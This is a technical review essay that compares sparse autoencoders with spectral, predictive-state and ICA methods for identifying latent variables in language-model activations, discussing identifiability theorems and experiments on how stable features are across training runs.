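# Spectral latent-state learning as an alternative to sparse autoencoders in interpretability

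## Latent variables in a network, and what it means to identify them

A latent variable is a quantity that is not directly observed but helps generate the observed data, as the topic of a conversation helps generate its words. Interpretability researchers study the numbers a trained neural network computes to find latent variables behind them, such as whether a passage is in French or whether a bracket is still open. Their usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites those numbers as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Two SAEs trained on the same data can learn rather different directions. Spectral methods, which come from an older statistical tradition, estimate latent structure by applying linear algebra to averages of the data. Under stated conditions, they provably recover that structure up to a known ambiguity. How useful this guarantee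 is depends on what counts as having found a latent variable.

### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token. That vector is an activation. In a transformer, the architecture of most current language models, the layers share one running vector per token position, the residual stream, and each layer computes an update from it and adds the update back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write layer $\ell$ as

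$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

leaving out some rescaling. The attention step moves information between token positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each position by itself.

The coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning. The axes matter inside an MLP because a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, but no such function acts on the residual stream. Rotating the stream, and the neighbouring weights to match, therefore leaves the computation unchanged, so anyone looking for a variable in the stream has to look for a direction.

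There may be more of these directions than the stream has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) models an activation as a weighted sum, $h = \sum_i f_i w_i$, where $f_i$ is the value of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its direction. The paper applies the term superposition when every direction in a set overlaps at least one other and a single decoder can still recover every value to within a stated tolerance.

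Their smallest example packs two on/off features into one number, $h = f_1 - f_2$, which is positive when only the first feature is on and negative when only the second is. The scheme fails only when both are on, because $h is then zero, as it is when both are off. If each feature is on with probability $p$, independently of the other, a decoder that clips negative values to zero explains a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, which approaches 1 as the features become rare. The best linear decoder explains half, however rare they are. Three non-negative features fit into a plane similarly, along directions 120 degrees apart. The clipping decoder exactly recovers any feature that is active alone, but equal amounts of all three cancel to the zero vector, which no decoder can distinguish from all three being off.

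Both examples give the decoder the directions, which nobody has for a trained network. Shi and colleagues therefore distinguish reading a feature's value from identifying its direction from a sample of activations. It can be possible to read the value even when the direction can't be identified. The debate between sparse and spectral methods is mostly about identifying directions. Despite the popularity of superposition, Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for large language models, because neurons that respond to several unrelated things can also arise in networks with enough neurons to represent each feature separately.

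### What a sparse autoencoder optimises

An SAE takes an activation $h$, computes a much longer vector of coefficients $z$, and rebuilds the activation as $Dz$. The columns of $D$ are the learned directions, and together they form the dictionary. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

$$\|h - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the absolute coefficients, weighted by a constant $\lambda$, and it pushes most coefficients to zero. Counting the non-zero coefficients would be a more direct penalty, but a count has zero slope almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot minimize it. Practitioners also tend to hold the columns of $D$ at length one, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking every coefficient and lengthening every column, without making the coefficients any sparser. The Top-k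 variant replaces the penalty with a rule that keeps only the $k$ largest coefficients for each activation, with $k$ commonly between 32 and 150.

Neither version of the objective rewards learning the same $D$ in separate training runs. In *Intrinsic Structure*, Dhor and Chen (2026) also object that the objective considers only one layer's activations and ignores both the computation that produced them and the computation that will use them.

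### Hidden Markov models and belief states

An SAE also treats each activation as a separate draw, ignoring their order. A hidden Markov model (HMM) instead has a latent state that changes over time. At each step, the process is in one of $m$ hidden states, emits a visible symbol, and moves at random to a next state. In the notation of *A Spectral Algorithm for Learning Hidden Markov Models* (Hsu, Kakade and Zhang, 2008), the transition matrix $T$ has entries $T_{ij} = \Pr(\text{next state } i \mid \text{current state } j)$, and the observation (or emission) matrix $O$ has entries $O_{xj} = \Pr(\text{symbol } x \mid \text{state } j)$. These matrices and a starting distribution over the states determine the probability of every sequence of symbols.

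An observer who knows the model but sees only the symbols can still keep a running list of probabilities for the hidden states. That list is the belief state $b$. When symbol $x$ arrives, Bayes' rule turns it into

$$b' = \frac{T\,\mathrm{diag}(O_x)\,b}{\mathbf{1}^\top T\,\mathrm{diag}(O_x)\,b},$$

where $O_x$ is the row of $O$ for that symbol. The diagonal matrix multiplies each state's probability by its chance of emitting $x$, $T$ moves everything on by one step, and the denominator makes the result sum to one.

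*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. It has three hidden states, one for each place in the cycle, and an observer who has seen no symbols gives each a probability of 1/3. If the first symbol observed is a 1, it was either the fixed 1 (probability 1/3) or a random bit that came up 1 (probability 1/6). The observer now gives a probability of 2/3 to the random bit coming next and 1/3 to the fixed 0. If another 1 follows, it must have been the random bit, so the observer knows where the process is in the cycle.

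If a 0 had followed instead, the observer would expect 0 and 1 equally at the next step, as at the start. The two belief states still differ, because the random bit cannot come next after "1, 0". A belief state can therefore contain information about later symbols that is missing from the next-symbol probabilities. It depends only on past symbols, so a network given those symbols could in principle compute it. Shai and colleagues found belief states in the residual streams of small transformers.

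### Identifiability and the ladder of ambiguities

Even unlimited data may not determine what the latent variables are. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a small example in which an observed quantity takes the values $u$ and $v$ half the time each. There could be two equally likely concepts, one that always yields $u$ and one that always yields $v$. Or one concept could occur three quarters of the time and yield $u$ in two thirds of those cases and $v$ in the rest, while a rarer concept always yields $v$. Both accounts predict exactly the same distribution of observations.

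A class of models is identifiable up to an equivalence relation if any two models in the class that produce the same data distribution are equivalent under that relation. Someone has to choose both the class, which amounts to a list of assumptions, and the relation, which is the ambiguity that remains under those assumptions and shrinks as they get stronger.

If we assume only that the mixing is linear, every invertible linear recombination of the latent variables fits the activations equally well. Suppose two latent variables with values 2 and 1 act along the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), giving the activation (3, 1). A second researcher could use the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and claim that the latent values are 3 and 1, where the first is the sum of the original two. Both accounts fit this activation and every other. Several results identify the latent variables only up to such a recombination.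 *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) starts from the theorem that networks trained for classification recover latent features up to a linear transformation, and the state that Hsu and colleagues learn for an HMM is the belief state multiplied by an unknown invertible matrix.

**Rotation.** Assume that the latent variables are independent and have variance one. The only remaining ambiguities are then rotations and reflections. If the variables are Gaussian, these assumptions cannot narrow the ambiguity further, because rotating or reflecting a round Gaussian cloud leaves it unchanged. For example, if $c_1$ and $c_2$ are independent standard Gaussians, so are $(c_1+c_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(c_1-c_2)/\sqrt{2}$.

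**Permutation with scaling.** With more features than dimensions, no linear map from features to activations can be invertible on all inputs, so identification has to rely on sparsity. Classical dictionary learning assumes that at most $s$ features are active at once and that any $2s$ of the directions are linearly independent. Two different sparse codes then never produce the same activation, since their difference would be a combination of at most $2s$ directions that adds up to zero. Squires and Ravikumar rederive the known result that these assumptions determine the dictionary up to order and scale. The scale is undetermined because doubling a direction and halving its coefficient leaves the activation unchanged. The three directions in the plane satisfy the independence condition for $s = 1$ but not for $s = 2$. Ordinary SAE training does not impose the condition, and Squires and Ravikumar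 note that the guarantee does not extend to the looser class of models that SAEs fit.

**Permutation only.** Suppose two independent variables each take the values +1 and −1 with equal probability, so that each again has variance one. After the 45-degree rotation used above, one new variable is zero exactly when the other is not. The new variables are therefore dependent, which makes the rotation detectable. Independent component analysis (ICA) exploits this by searching for the directions along which the data are least Gaussian, and it works if at most one latent variable is Gaussian. Squires and Ravikumar give the remaining ambiguity as relabelling alone. Strictly, the signs are also undetermined, since flipping the sign of a variable violates none of the assumptions.

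An eigenvector of a square matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalue is the factor. Rewriting the matrix $A$ in other coordinates, as $PAP^{-1}$, is called a similarity transformation. It changes the entries of the matrix and the coordinates of the eigenvectors but not the eigenvalues, so the eigenvalues are determined except for their order. Dhor and Chen build their theory on this fact. However, a list of eigenvalues does not by itself pick out a direction in the residual stream.

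Singular values are the corresponding quantities for a matrix of any shape. They are the factors by which the matrix stretches a particular set of perpendicular directions. The number of non-zero singular values is the matrix's rank, which measures how many independent patterns the matrix contains. Under the conditions of Hsu and colleagues, a matrix recording how often each symbol of an HMM follows each other symbol has rank equal to the number of hidden states.

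### Stable, true and readable

*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of identifiability. Statistical identifiability means that training the same model again gives the same representation, up to a simple transformation and a small error. Structural identifiability means that the representation matches the variables that generated the data. A method can have the first without the second. For example, principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance. It gives the same directions every time on the same data if the variances differ, but those directions cannot all be right when the true ones are not perpendicular. Structural identifiability does imply statistical identifiability, because two runs that both match the true variables also match each other.

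To measure stability on real models, Nelson and colleagues tried to align the representations of two separately trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. The error, as a fraction of the representation's diameter, was 0.219 for the best reordering of coordinates, 0.150 for the best rigid map (a rotation or reflection, with rescaling) and 0.131 for the best linear map. ICA, which is not told which activations correspond, reached 0.202, about a quarter of the way from reordering to the rigid map. The error does fall in practice as more general maps are allowed, though even the linear match is some way from exact. The underlying theorem assumes perfect optimisation on unlimited data.

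Recovery of the true variables is harder to measure than agreement between runs, because nobody has a list of the variables a language model uses. Researchers can test it only on data they generated themselves, for instance from a known HMM. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) therefore treats run-to-run agreement as the minimum requirement for an SAE, because poor agreement between runs implies poor recovery of any ground truth.

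Whether people can understand an identified variable is a separate question, since a network may well use variables that people have no word for. A good interpretability score also proves little about the direction it was given to. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained SAEs on several interpretability tests. Dhor and Chen prove that their eigenvalues are identifiable, but conclude that the identifiable object and the legible one are not the same.

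### Four answers

Researchers have given four kinds of answer to the question of which procedure can recover latent variables that a trained network and its data determine, and under what assumptions.

Sparse dictionaries rest on the assumption that few features are active at once. Cunningham, Bricken, Templeton, Gao and their colleagues developed sparse autoencoders for language models, and Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello are trying to make these autoencoders stable.

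**Predictive states** summarise the past by what it implies about future observations, so one can estimate the latent state from visible sequences. Jaeger and Littman developed early versions around 2000, and Hsu, Kakade and Zhang gave an efficient algorithm with a proof. For language models, *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) introduces the extended logit matrix, a table of next-token scores for many pasts, each followed by many continuations.

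**Higher moments** are averages of products of three or more quantities. They can determine the rotation that averages of products of pairs leave ambiguous. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) applies the same idea, using ICA, to the activations of three pretrained models with up to about two billion parameters.

**Layer-to-layer dynamics** treats depth as time. A layer is nonlinear, but one can choose a set of functions of the activation and look for the linear map that carries their values from one layer to the next. The eigenvalues of that map are the Koopman spectrum. Dhor and Chen argue for this approach, and *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) takes a similar one.

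Most of these researchers do not present their methods as alternatives to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Liu and Han offer ICA as a first look that takes little compute and helps to decide where a large dictionary is worth training, and they say outright that it does not replace SAEs. Dhor and Chen turn their theory into an extra penalty for SAE training. Hsu, Kakade and Zhang had speech, text and DNA sequences in mind, years before anyone trained an SAE on a transformer.

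## The case for sparse autoencoders, and what can be proved about them

Researchers adopted SAEs largely because they scale. SAEs are trained with ordinary gradient descent, and the language model generates activations as needed, so nobody has to store them. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical training run at hundreds of millions to billions of tokens. Researchers have trained SAEs on models as large as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet.

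SAEs also return more directions than a layer has dimensions. The residual stream of Pythia-160M has 768 dimensions, so a singular value decomposition of its activations gives at most 768 directions. An SAE trained on the same activations can have 4,096 or 16,384. If the network uses superposition, a method limited to 768 directions has to miss some features or merge them.

Barez and colleagues trace SAEs to decades of work on sparse coding, which looks for a few directions in a known dictionary that add up to a given vector, and on dictionary learning, which finds the dictionary too. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) defends SAEs with a version of the uniqueness theorem for dictionary learning that also gives a sufficient number of examples. For a dictionary of $K$ directions with at most $k$ active at once, a suitable set of $k\binom{K}{k}^2$ codes determines the directions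 if the reconstruction is exact.

For 4,096 directions with 40 active, the formula gives about $10^{194}$ as a sufficient number of examples, but fewer can be enough. In a synthetic test by Song and colleagues with 16 directions and 3 active, the formula gives 940,800, yet TopK SAEs recovered the true directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 from only 50,000 examples. Exact reconstruction is a harder requirement to meet, because SAEs on real models always leave some error. Song and colleagues reply that TopK training pushes towards the theorem's conditions, since an encoder that reconstructs perfectly must undo the decoder. But perfect reconstruction only requires this for codes that occur in the data, while the theorem requires it for every code with $k$ active entries.

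Classical sparse coding algorithms search for a good code separately for each example, which is too slow for a billion tokens. An SAE replaces the search with one matrix multiplication and a rule that zeroes most of the result. This makes SAEs practical, but they can miss codes that a proper search would find.

### How far two training runs agree

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares two TopK SAEs trained on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their random starting weights differed. Paulo and Belrose paired the features one to one to maximise the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder's vectors and once using the decoder's. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of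 at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the features were shared. When they trained seven more SAEs, about 35% of a typical SAE's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30% of their features.

Some of the unshared features are interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automatically written description of it scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting where it would be active. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to single characters inside longer words.

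Song and colleagues report higher agreement for the same language model. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on the residual stream at layer 8, and the average cosine similarity between paired decoder directions was 0.80. The two results conflict less than they seem to. An average of 0.80 can include many mismatches, and in one comparison about 17% of the pairs had a similarity below 0.58. Song and colleagues also ignored the encoder and, for each type of SAE, chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement. Their dictionary was half the size, and Paulo and Belrose had found that agreement is higher with smaller dictionaries.

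Agreement also depends heavily on how often a feature is active. In Song and colleagues' experiments, average similarity rose from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most common. Anyone looking for a rare behaviour should therefore expect less stability than the headline figure indicates.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the other 95. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Deleting unstable features did far less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions than deleting a quarter as many stable ones.

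Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The stable share of features collapsed, although the automatic descriptions of features could still score well. This is good evidence for SAEs, because the features that recur seem to reflect something GPT-2 learned.

It is less clear which type of SAE is most stable. Gerasimov and colleagues found that only 0.3% of features were unstable in an SAE with the older $\ell_1$ penalty, but it explained less of the variance (83%) than a TopK SAE with about the same number of active features (89%). Paulo and Belrose also found $\ell_1$ SAEs more stable. Song and colleagues found the opposite on Pythia-160M, where many features of the $\ell_1$ SAE were hardly ever active. Differences in tuning may explain these conflicting results.

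### Data, optimisation or ambiguity

Two SAE training runs can learn different features because they saw too little data, because gradient descent got stuck in different places, or because the objective has several equally good solutions. Ghosh and colleagues prove that without these problems, an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data converges to the same features as one trained on all of it, as the amount of data grows. The result follows almost directly from the assumptions, but they are a useful list of what to check when two runs learn different features.

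Training on more data makes SAE features more reproducible. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, only 2% of features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Yet reconstruction was only slightly worse than the reference at 5 million tokens and generally very close to it at 50 million. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found reproducible features. More data doesn't remove the problem entirely. In the GPT-2 experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

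Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local optima of the training objective. Gerasimov and colleagues also find signs of ambiguity. Individual unstable directions rarely recur, but the subspace they span does, as if each run had found different axes for the same subspace. They tested this explanation on synthetic data with 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, while features in the crowded plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The pattern is weaker in GPT-2, where the unstable directions have an effective dimension of about 60% of the full space, compared with 80% for the stable ones, so they are "low-rank" only by comparison. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that all instability arises this way.

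### One vector, two equally sparse codes

A crowded plane is easy to study by hand. Take the four directions

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \quad d_2 = (0, 1), \quad d_3 = (0.8, 0.6), \quad d_4 = (0.6, 0.8),$$

and allow two of them to be active at once. Then

$$(1.4,\ 1.4) = 1.4\,d_1 + 1.4\,d_2 = d_3 + d_4 .$$

Both codes have two positive coefficients and reconstruct the vector exactly, so the TopK objective does not favour either. An $\ell_1$ penalty would favour the code that uses $d_3$ and $d_4$, because its coefficients sum to 2 rather than 2.8. That sum is smaller only because $d_3$ and $d_4$ lie closer to the vector, which is not evidence that the network uses them.

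In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson and colleagues prove an impossibility theorem by constructing a dictionary of this kind. For any continuous encoder that uses this dictionary with at most $k$ active features, there is another continuous encoder that is equally sparse and reconstructs every input just as well, but activates different features on some inputs. Two SAEs could therefore share every dictionary direction and still activate different features on the same sentence. A researcher who explains the model's output by listing the active features would get a different explanation from each SAE.

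The abstract presents this as a theoretical demonstration that SAEs are highly unstable, which is more than the theorem proves. The dictionary in the proof has all its directions in a subspace of only $k$ dimensions, and there is no reason to expect that of a trained SAE. The theorem's practical relevance depends on how close real dictionaries come to this bad case.

### Restricted isometry and its relaxed form

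The restricted isometry property (RIP), a condition from the theory of compressed sensing, measures how safely a dictionary $D$ keeps sparse codes apart. It requires

$$(1-\delta)\,\|z\|^2 \;\le\; \|Dz\|^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta)\,\|z\|^2$$

for every sufficiently sparse code $z$, with $\delta$ below 1. In words, decoding a sparse code roughly preserves its length. To compare two codes with $k$ active entries each, one needs the property for codes with up to $2k$. In the example above, the difference between the two codes is $(1.4, 1.4, -1, -1)$, which the dictionary sends to zero, so the condition fails.

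The classical theorem only requires that different codes give different activations. The restricted isometry property (RIP) also keeps those activations a certain distance apart, which matters when the reconstruction has errors. Checking this property for 4,096 directions and 80 active entries would require testing about $10^{170}$ combinations.

Nelson and colleagues therefore check only combinations that the data produce. Their approximate RIP pools the active directions of two codes from the SAE and requires the inequality to hold for every code that uses only those directions. The guarantee applies only to the data distribution behind the SAE's codes. An unusual input, which may be what a safety researcher cares about, can activate a combination that the condition doesn't cover.

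For a pooled set $S$, let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of $D_S^\top D_S$, the table of inner products between its directions. Nelson and colleagues measure

$$\mathcal{R}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_i (\lambda_i - 1)^2,$$

which is zero when the directions are perpendicular. The four directions in the example score 1.46. SAEs trained on Pythia-160M score between 0.11 and 0.18, even though the procedure deliberately picks sets likely to cause trouble.

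These scores are encouraging, but they can't establish the condition, because the theorem requires a limit on the worst eigenvalue and $\mathcal{R}$ is an average. A zero eigenvalue means two different codes can give the same activation, yet among 80 eigenvalues it adds only 0.0125 to the score.

Another way to spread the directions out is to penalise the overlap between every pair. When the directions overlap less, the codes don't have to be as sparse for identifiability. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, applied this penalty to an SAE for Gemma 2 2B and found no loss of accuracy on school mathematics problems. However, they also fine-tuned the language model around the new SAE, which gives a model with tidier features but may not reveal much about the features of the original.

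### The near-identifiability theorem

Besides having well-separated directions, the features must appear in different combinations in the data. Nelson and colleagues assume that for every direction, some pair of observed codes shares that direction and no other. Two features that always occur together violate this assumption. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the more general point that no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate such features without extra assumptions. Nelson and colleagues also assume that the coefficients of each active set vary enough to fill some region of $k$-dimensional space.

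Now take two SAEs that satisfy these conditions and reconstruct every input to within a distance $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, one can reorder the second dictionary, and flip signs where necessary, so that every pair of matched directions satisfies

$$\|d_i - s_i\, d'_{\pi(i)}\| \;\le\; 2\left(1 + \frac{2}{\alpha}\right)\frac{2\sqrt{k}\;\varepsilon}{\zeta\sqrt{1-\delta}}, \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{1 - \left(\frac{2\delta}{1+\delta}\right)^2}.$$

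Here $\pi$ is the reordering, $s_i$ is a sign, and $\zeta$ measures how varied the coefficients are. A similar bound holds for the codes. Both bounds go to zero as the reconstruction error goes to zero.

The proof is geometric. Each set of $k$ active directions spans a flat patch. If both SAEs reconstruct the same varied inputs well, a patch from one must lie close to a patch from the other. Nelson and colleagues take two patches that share a single direction and show that their counterparts in the other SAE must also share a single direction, close to the original. They repeat this for every direction to match the whole dictionary.

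After the paper's acceptance, Nelson and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to help formalise the argument in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. This exposed a gap. The original assumption provided varied examples that share an active set in one SAE, but the argument needs them to share an active set in the other SAE too. A stronger assumption fixed this. Lean has checked the bounds above, but the step from the assumption about the data to the varied examples has only a conventional written proof.

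### What the identifiable SAE gains

Nelson and colleagues used the theory to make three changes to the TopK SAE. First, they let coefficients be negative and kept the $k$ largest in absolute value. An ordinary TopK SAE often uses two entries for a direction and its opposite, which wastes an entry and violates the separation condition. Second, they added $\mathcal{R}$ to the training loss as a penalty. The SAE with these two changes is called the identifiable SAE, or iSAE. The third change, which gives a further version called iSAE-ME, replaces the one-step encoder with five rounds of refinement, bringing it closer to a proper search for a sparse code.

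Nelson and colleagues first tested these SAEs on synthetic data, with 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions and 40 active at once. They compared the active sets of separately trained SAEs by dividing the number of features in both sets by the number in either. This overlap was 0.11 for the TopK SAE and 0.997 for iSAE-ME. The new encoder accounted for most of the increase, since the overlap without it was 0.49. When Nelson and colleagues replaced the iSAE's encoder with a classical search algorithm and kept its dictionary, the overlap was 0.91, so the dictionary was already good and its encoder was limiting the overlap.

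The results on layer 12 of Pythia-160M were more mixed:

| SAE | Squared reconstruction error | Similarity of directions between runs | Overlap of active sets between runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| TopK with negative coefficients | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

Even for ordinary TopK SAEs, when directions have an average similarity of 0.81, the active sets overlap by only 0.40. Song and colleagues' comparison of dictionaries would not detect this difference.

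The changes don't improve both stability and reconstruction in the same SAE. The iSAE is more stable than the TopK baseline but reconstructs slightly worse. The iSAE-ME reconstructs best, but its directions and active sets agree less than the baseline's, although its coefficients differ less. The worst result for the theory is that allowing negative coefficients alone gave the most stable SAE in the table, and adding the penalty reduced the overlap. The penalty did help the classical search algorithm, whose overlap rose from 0.40 to 0.47, so it seems to improve the dictionary in a way that the trained encoder can't use. On DINOv2, a vision model, the penalty also helped the SAE's own encoder, raising the overlap from 0.52 to 0.59.

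Nelson and colleagues attribute most of the remaining instability to optimisation, but acknowledge that the SAEs may be too small. The increase in training time is modest. Training iSAE-ME on 512 million activations took about five hours, compared with four for the baseline.

### When the true features come back

Two stable SAEs could still agree on the wrong features. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, ask when an SAE recovers the true ones. They assume that the network mixes non-negative features $x$ into an activation $Wx$, and they study a simple SAE that has no bias terms or sparsity penalty and uses the same weights to encode and decode. If the superposed features point in opposite pairs or form regular polygons, they prove that $W^\top$ is an optimal encoder. The decoder directions are then exactly right. The feature values, which come out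 as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x)$, often are not. (ReLU sets negative numbers to zero.)

In the first example from Cui and colleagues, one feature has its own dimension and two others point in opposite directions along a second dimension. When the true values are (0.5, 1.0, 0.8), the SAE returns (0.5, 0.2, 0). Cui and colleagues call this feature shrinking and count it as a failure of the SAE. That seems harsh, because both sets of values produce exactly the same activation, so no method that uses only the activation could tell them apart.

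More of the error comes from the SAE itself in the other example, where three directions lie 120 degrees apart in a plane and the true values are (0.7, 0.5, 0.3). These values also can't be recovered from the activation, because subtracting 0.3 from each leaves it unchanged. But the resulting code, (0.4, 0.2, 0), is sparser and reconstructs the activation exactly, while the SAE returns (0.3, 0, 0). Its one-step encoder outputs zero for the second feature because the overlap with the first cancels it. Repeated refinement can correct this kind of mistake.

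An SAE can fully recover a network's features when they are extremely rare. As the probability that any given feature is active approaches zero, hardly any activation contains more than one feature, so features almost never interfere with each other. Cui and colleagues prove that the correct solution is then optimal, and that it is unique up to order if the SAE has exactly as many features as the network. SAEs with dozens of active features per token are far from this limit. For less sparse cases, Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight in the loss to dimensions that mix many features. This made features easier to interpret in their experiments but does not restore the guarantee.

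In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) assume that each activation is a sparse, non-negative combination of unknown features. Their algorithm adjusts the bias of each SAE neuron during training so that the neuron is active sometimes, but not too often. They prove that the algorithm recovers every feature under stated conditions on the data, and describe it as the first SAE training algorithm with such a proof.

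The proof covers a simplified version of the algorithm. The practical version, Group Bias Adaptation, sorts neurons into groups with different target rates of activity. On the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, it matched the best available trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and its features were more consistent across runs than those of TopK SAEs. These results don't show that Qwen's activations meet the conditions of the proof.

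### Using neighbouring tokens

None of these guarantees uses token order, and standard SAE training ignores it too, even though a text usually stays on the same topic for many tokens. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling et al., 2025) argues that ignoring token order is why SAEs so often return shallow features, such as one for the word "The" at the start of a sentence.

The temporal SAE reserves 20% of its features for high-level information. An extra loss term trains these features to be more alike for two adjacent tokens than for tokens from different passages. Without the comparison to other passages, the SAE could satisfy this term by making the features constant. The other 80% can change freely from token to token and help reconstruct what the high-level features leave out.

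Bhalla and colleagues tested temporal SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Simple classifiers predicted a passage's topic, and which passage a token came from, much better from temporal SAE features than from those of other SAEs. They predicted parts of speech about as well from either, and the temporal SAEs' reconstruction remained competitive. On a text stitched together from Newton's *Principia*, a genetics question and the Bhagavad Gita, the temporal SAE's high-level features changed where the source changed, while an ordinary SAE's features changed at nearly every token. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) works with chunks of text instead of single tokens and uses the temporal SAE as one of its baselines.

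Temporal SAEs reward similar codes at adjacent tokens, which answers the complaint that SAEs ignore order, but only for features that change slowly. In the process that emits a 0, a 1 and a random bit in turn, the hidden state changes at every step, so this reward would make it harder to find. Rewarding slowness also doesn't determine which slow directions are the right ones, since a mixture of two slow features is also slow. Nor does it model how one state leads to the next, as an HMM does. Dhor and Chen propose a different penalty for SAEs, which applies to changes between layers.

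### Do SAEs still lack guarantees?

SAEs now have some guarantees. Chen and colleagues proved a recovery theorem for a training algorithm, and Nelson and colleagues proved a theorem that applies to any two SAEs that meet its conditions. But no one has yet proved that SAEs trained on a real language model meet either theorem's conditions, and judging by the published numbers, they don't seem to meet those of the second.

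In the most favourable case for that theorem, the directions are perfectly separated ($\delta = 0$). With 40 active features and inputs scaled to length one as in the experiments, the diversity constant $\zeta$ is at most 1, and the theorem requires a reconstruction error below about 0.0066 on every input, or a squared error of about 0.00004. The best SAE on Pythia-160M has an average squared error of 0.148, more than 3,000 times as large. The requirement is stricter than necessary, since iSAE-ME was almost perfectly stable on synthetic data with a squared error of 0.001. Still, for now the stability of an SAE on a real model has to be measured by retraining it, and current measurements show considerable disagreement about which features are active.

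## The case for predictive states learned from short sequences

The predictive approach starts from a sequence model's task, which is to predict later tokens from earlier ones, and defines the model's state as the information that earlier tokens carry about later ones. Unlike the guarantees for SAEs, it assumes nothing about how a network packs features into one activation.

If every continuation has the same probability after one passage as after another, a predictor gains nothing by distinguishing the two passages, however different they look. If even one continuation differs in probability, a perfect predictor has to distinguish them.

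*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) turns this idea into a definition. A summary $b_t$ of the tokens $x_{1:t}$ counts as a state if

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x_{t+1:T}) \mid b_t] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_{t+1:T}) \mid x_{1:t}]$$

for every bounded function $f$ of the future tokens. In other words, the summary is as useful as the whole text, whatever one wants to predict. (The paper calls any such summary a belief state, which is a broader use of the term than the list of hidden-state probabilities in an HMM.) A complete copy of the text also satisfies the definition, so the interesting question is how small a summary can be.

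One attraction of defining states this way is that, unlike guesses about hidden states, predictions can be checked against data. Expectation maximisation, the usual way to fit an HMM, alternates between guessing the hidden states and refitting the model to those guesses. Like SAE training, it can get stuck in different local optima depending on where it starts. A method that works only with predictions doesn't need to guess the hidden states.

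### Operators, tests and a probability clock

Jaeger (2000), in *Observable operator models for discrete stochastic time series*, represents the state after a given past as a function that assigns a probability to every continuation. Each new symbol updates this function. Jaeger proved that the update is linear, apart from a rescaling, so each symbol acts on the state as a linear operator. He called these observable operators because the sequence of symbols we observe is also the sequence of operators applied to the state.

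For an HMM, the operator for symbol $x$ is the matrix $A_x = T\,\mathrm{diag}(O_x)$ from the numerator of the belief update. If $\pi$ is the starting distribution over hidden states, multiplying the operators gives the probability of any sequence:

$$\Pr(x_1, \dots, x_t) = \mathbf{1}^\top A_{x_t} \cdots A_{x_1} \pi .$$

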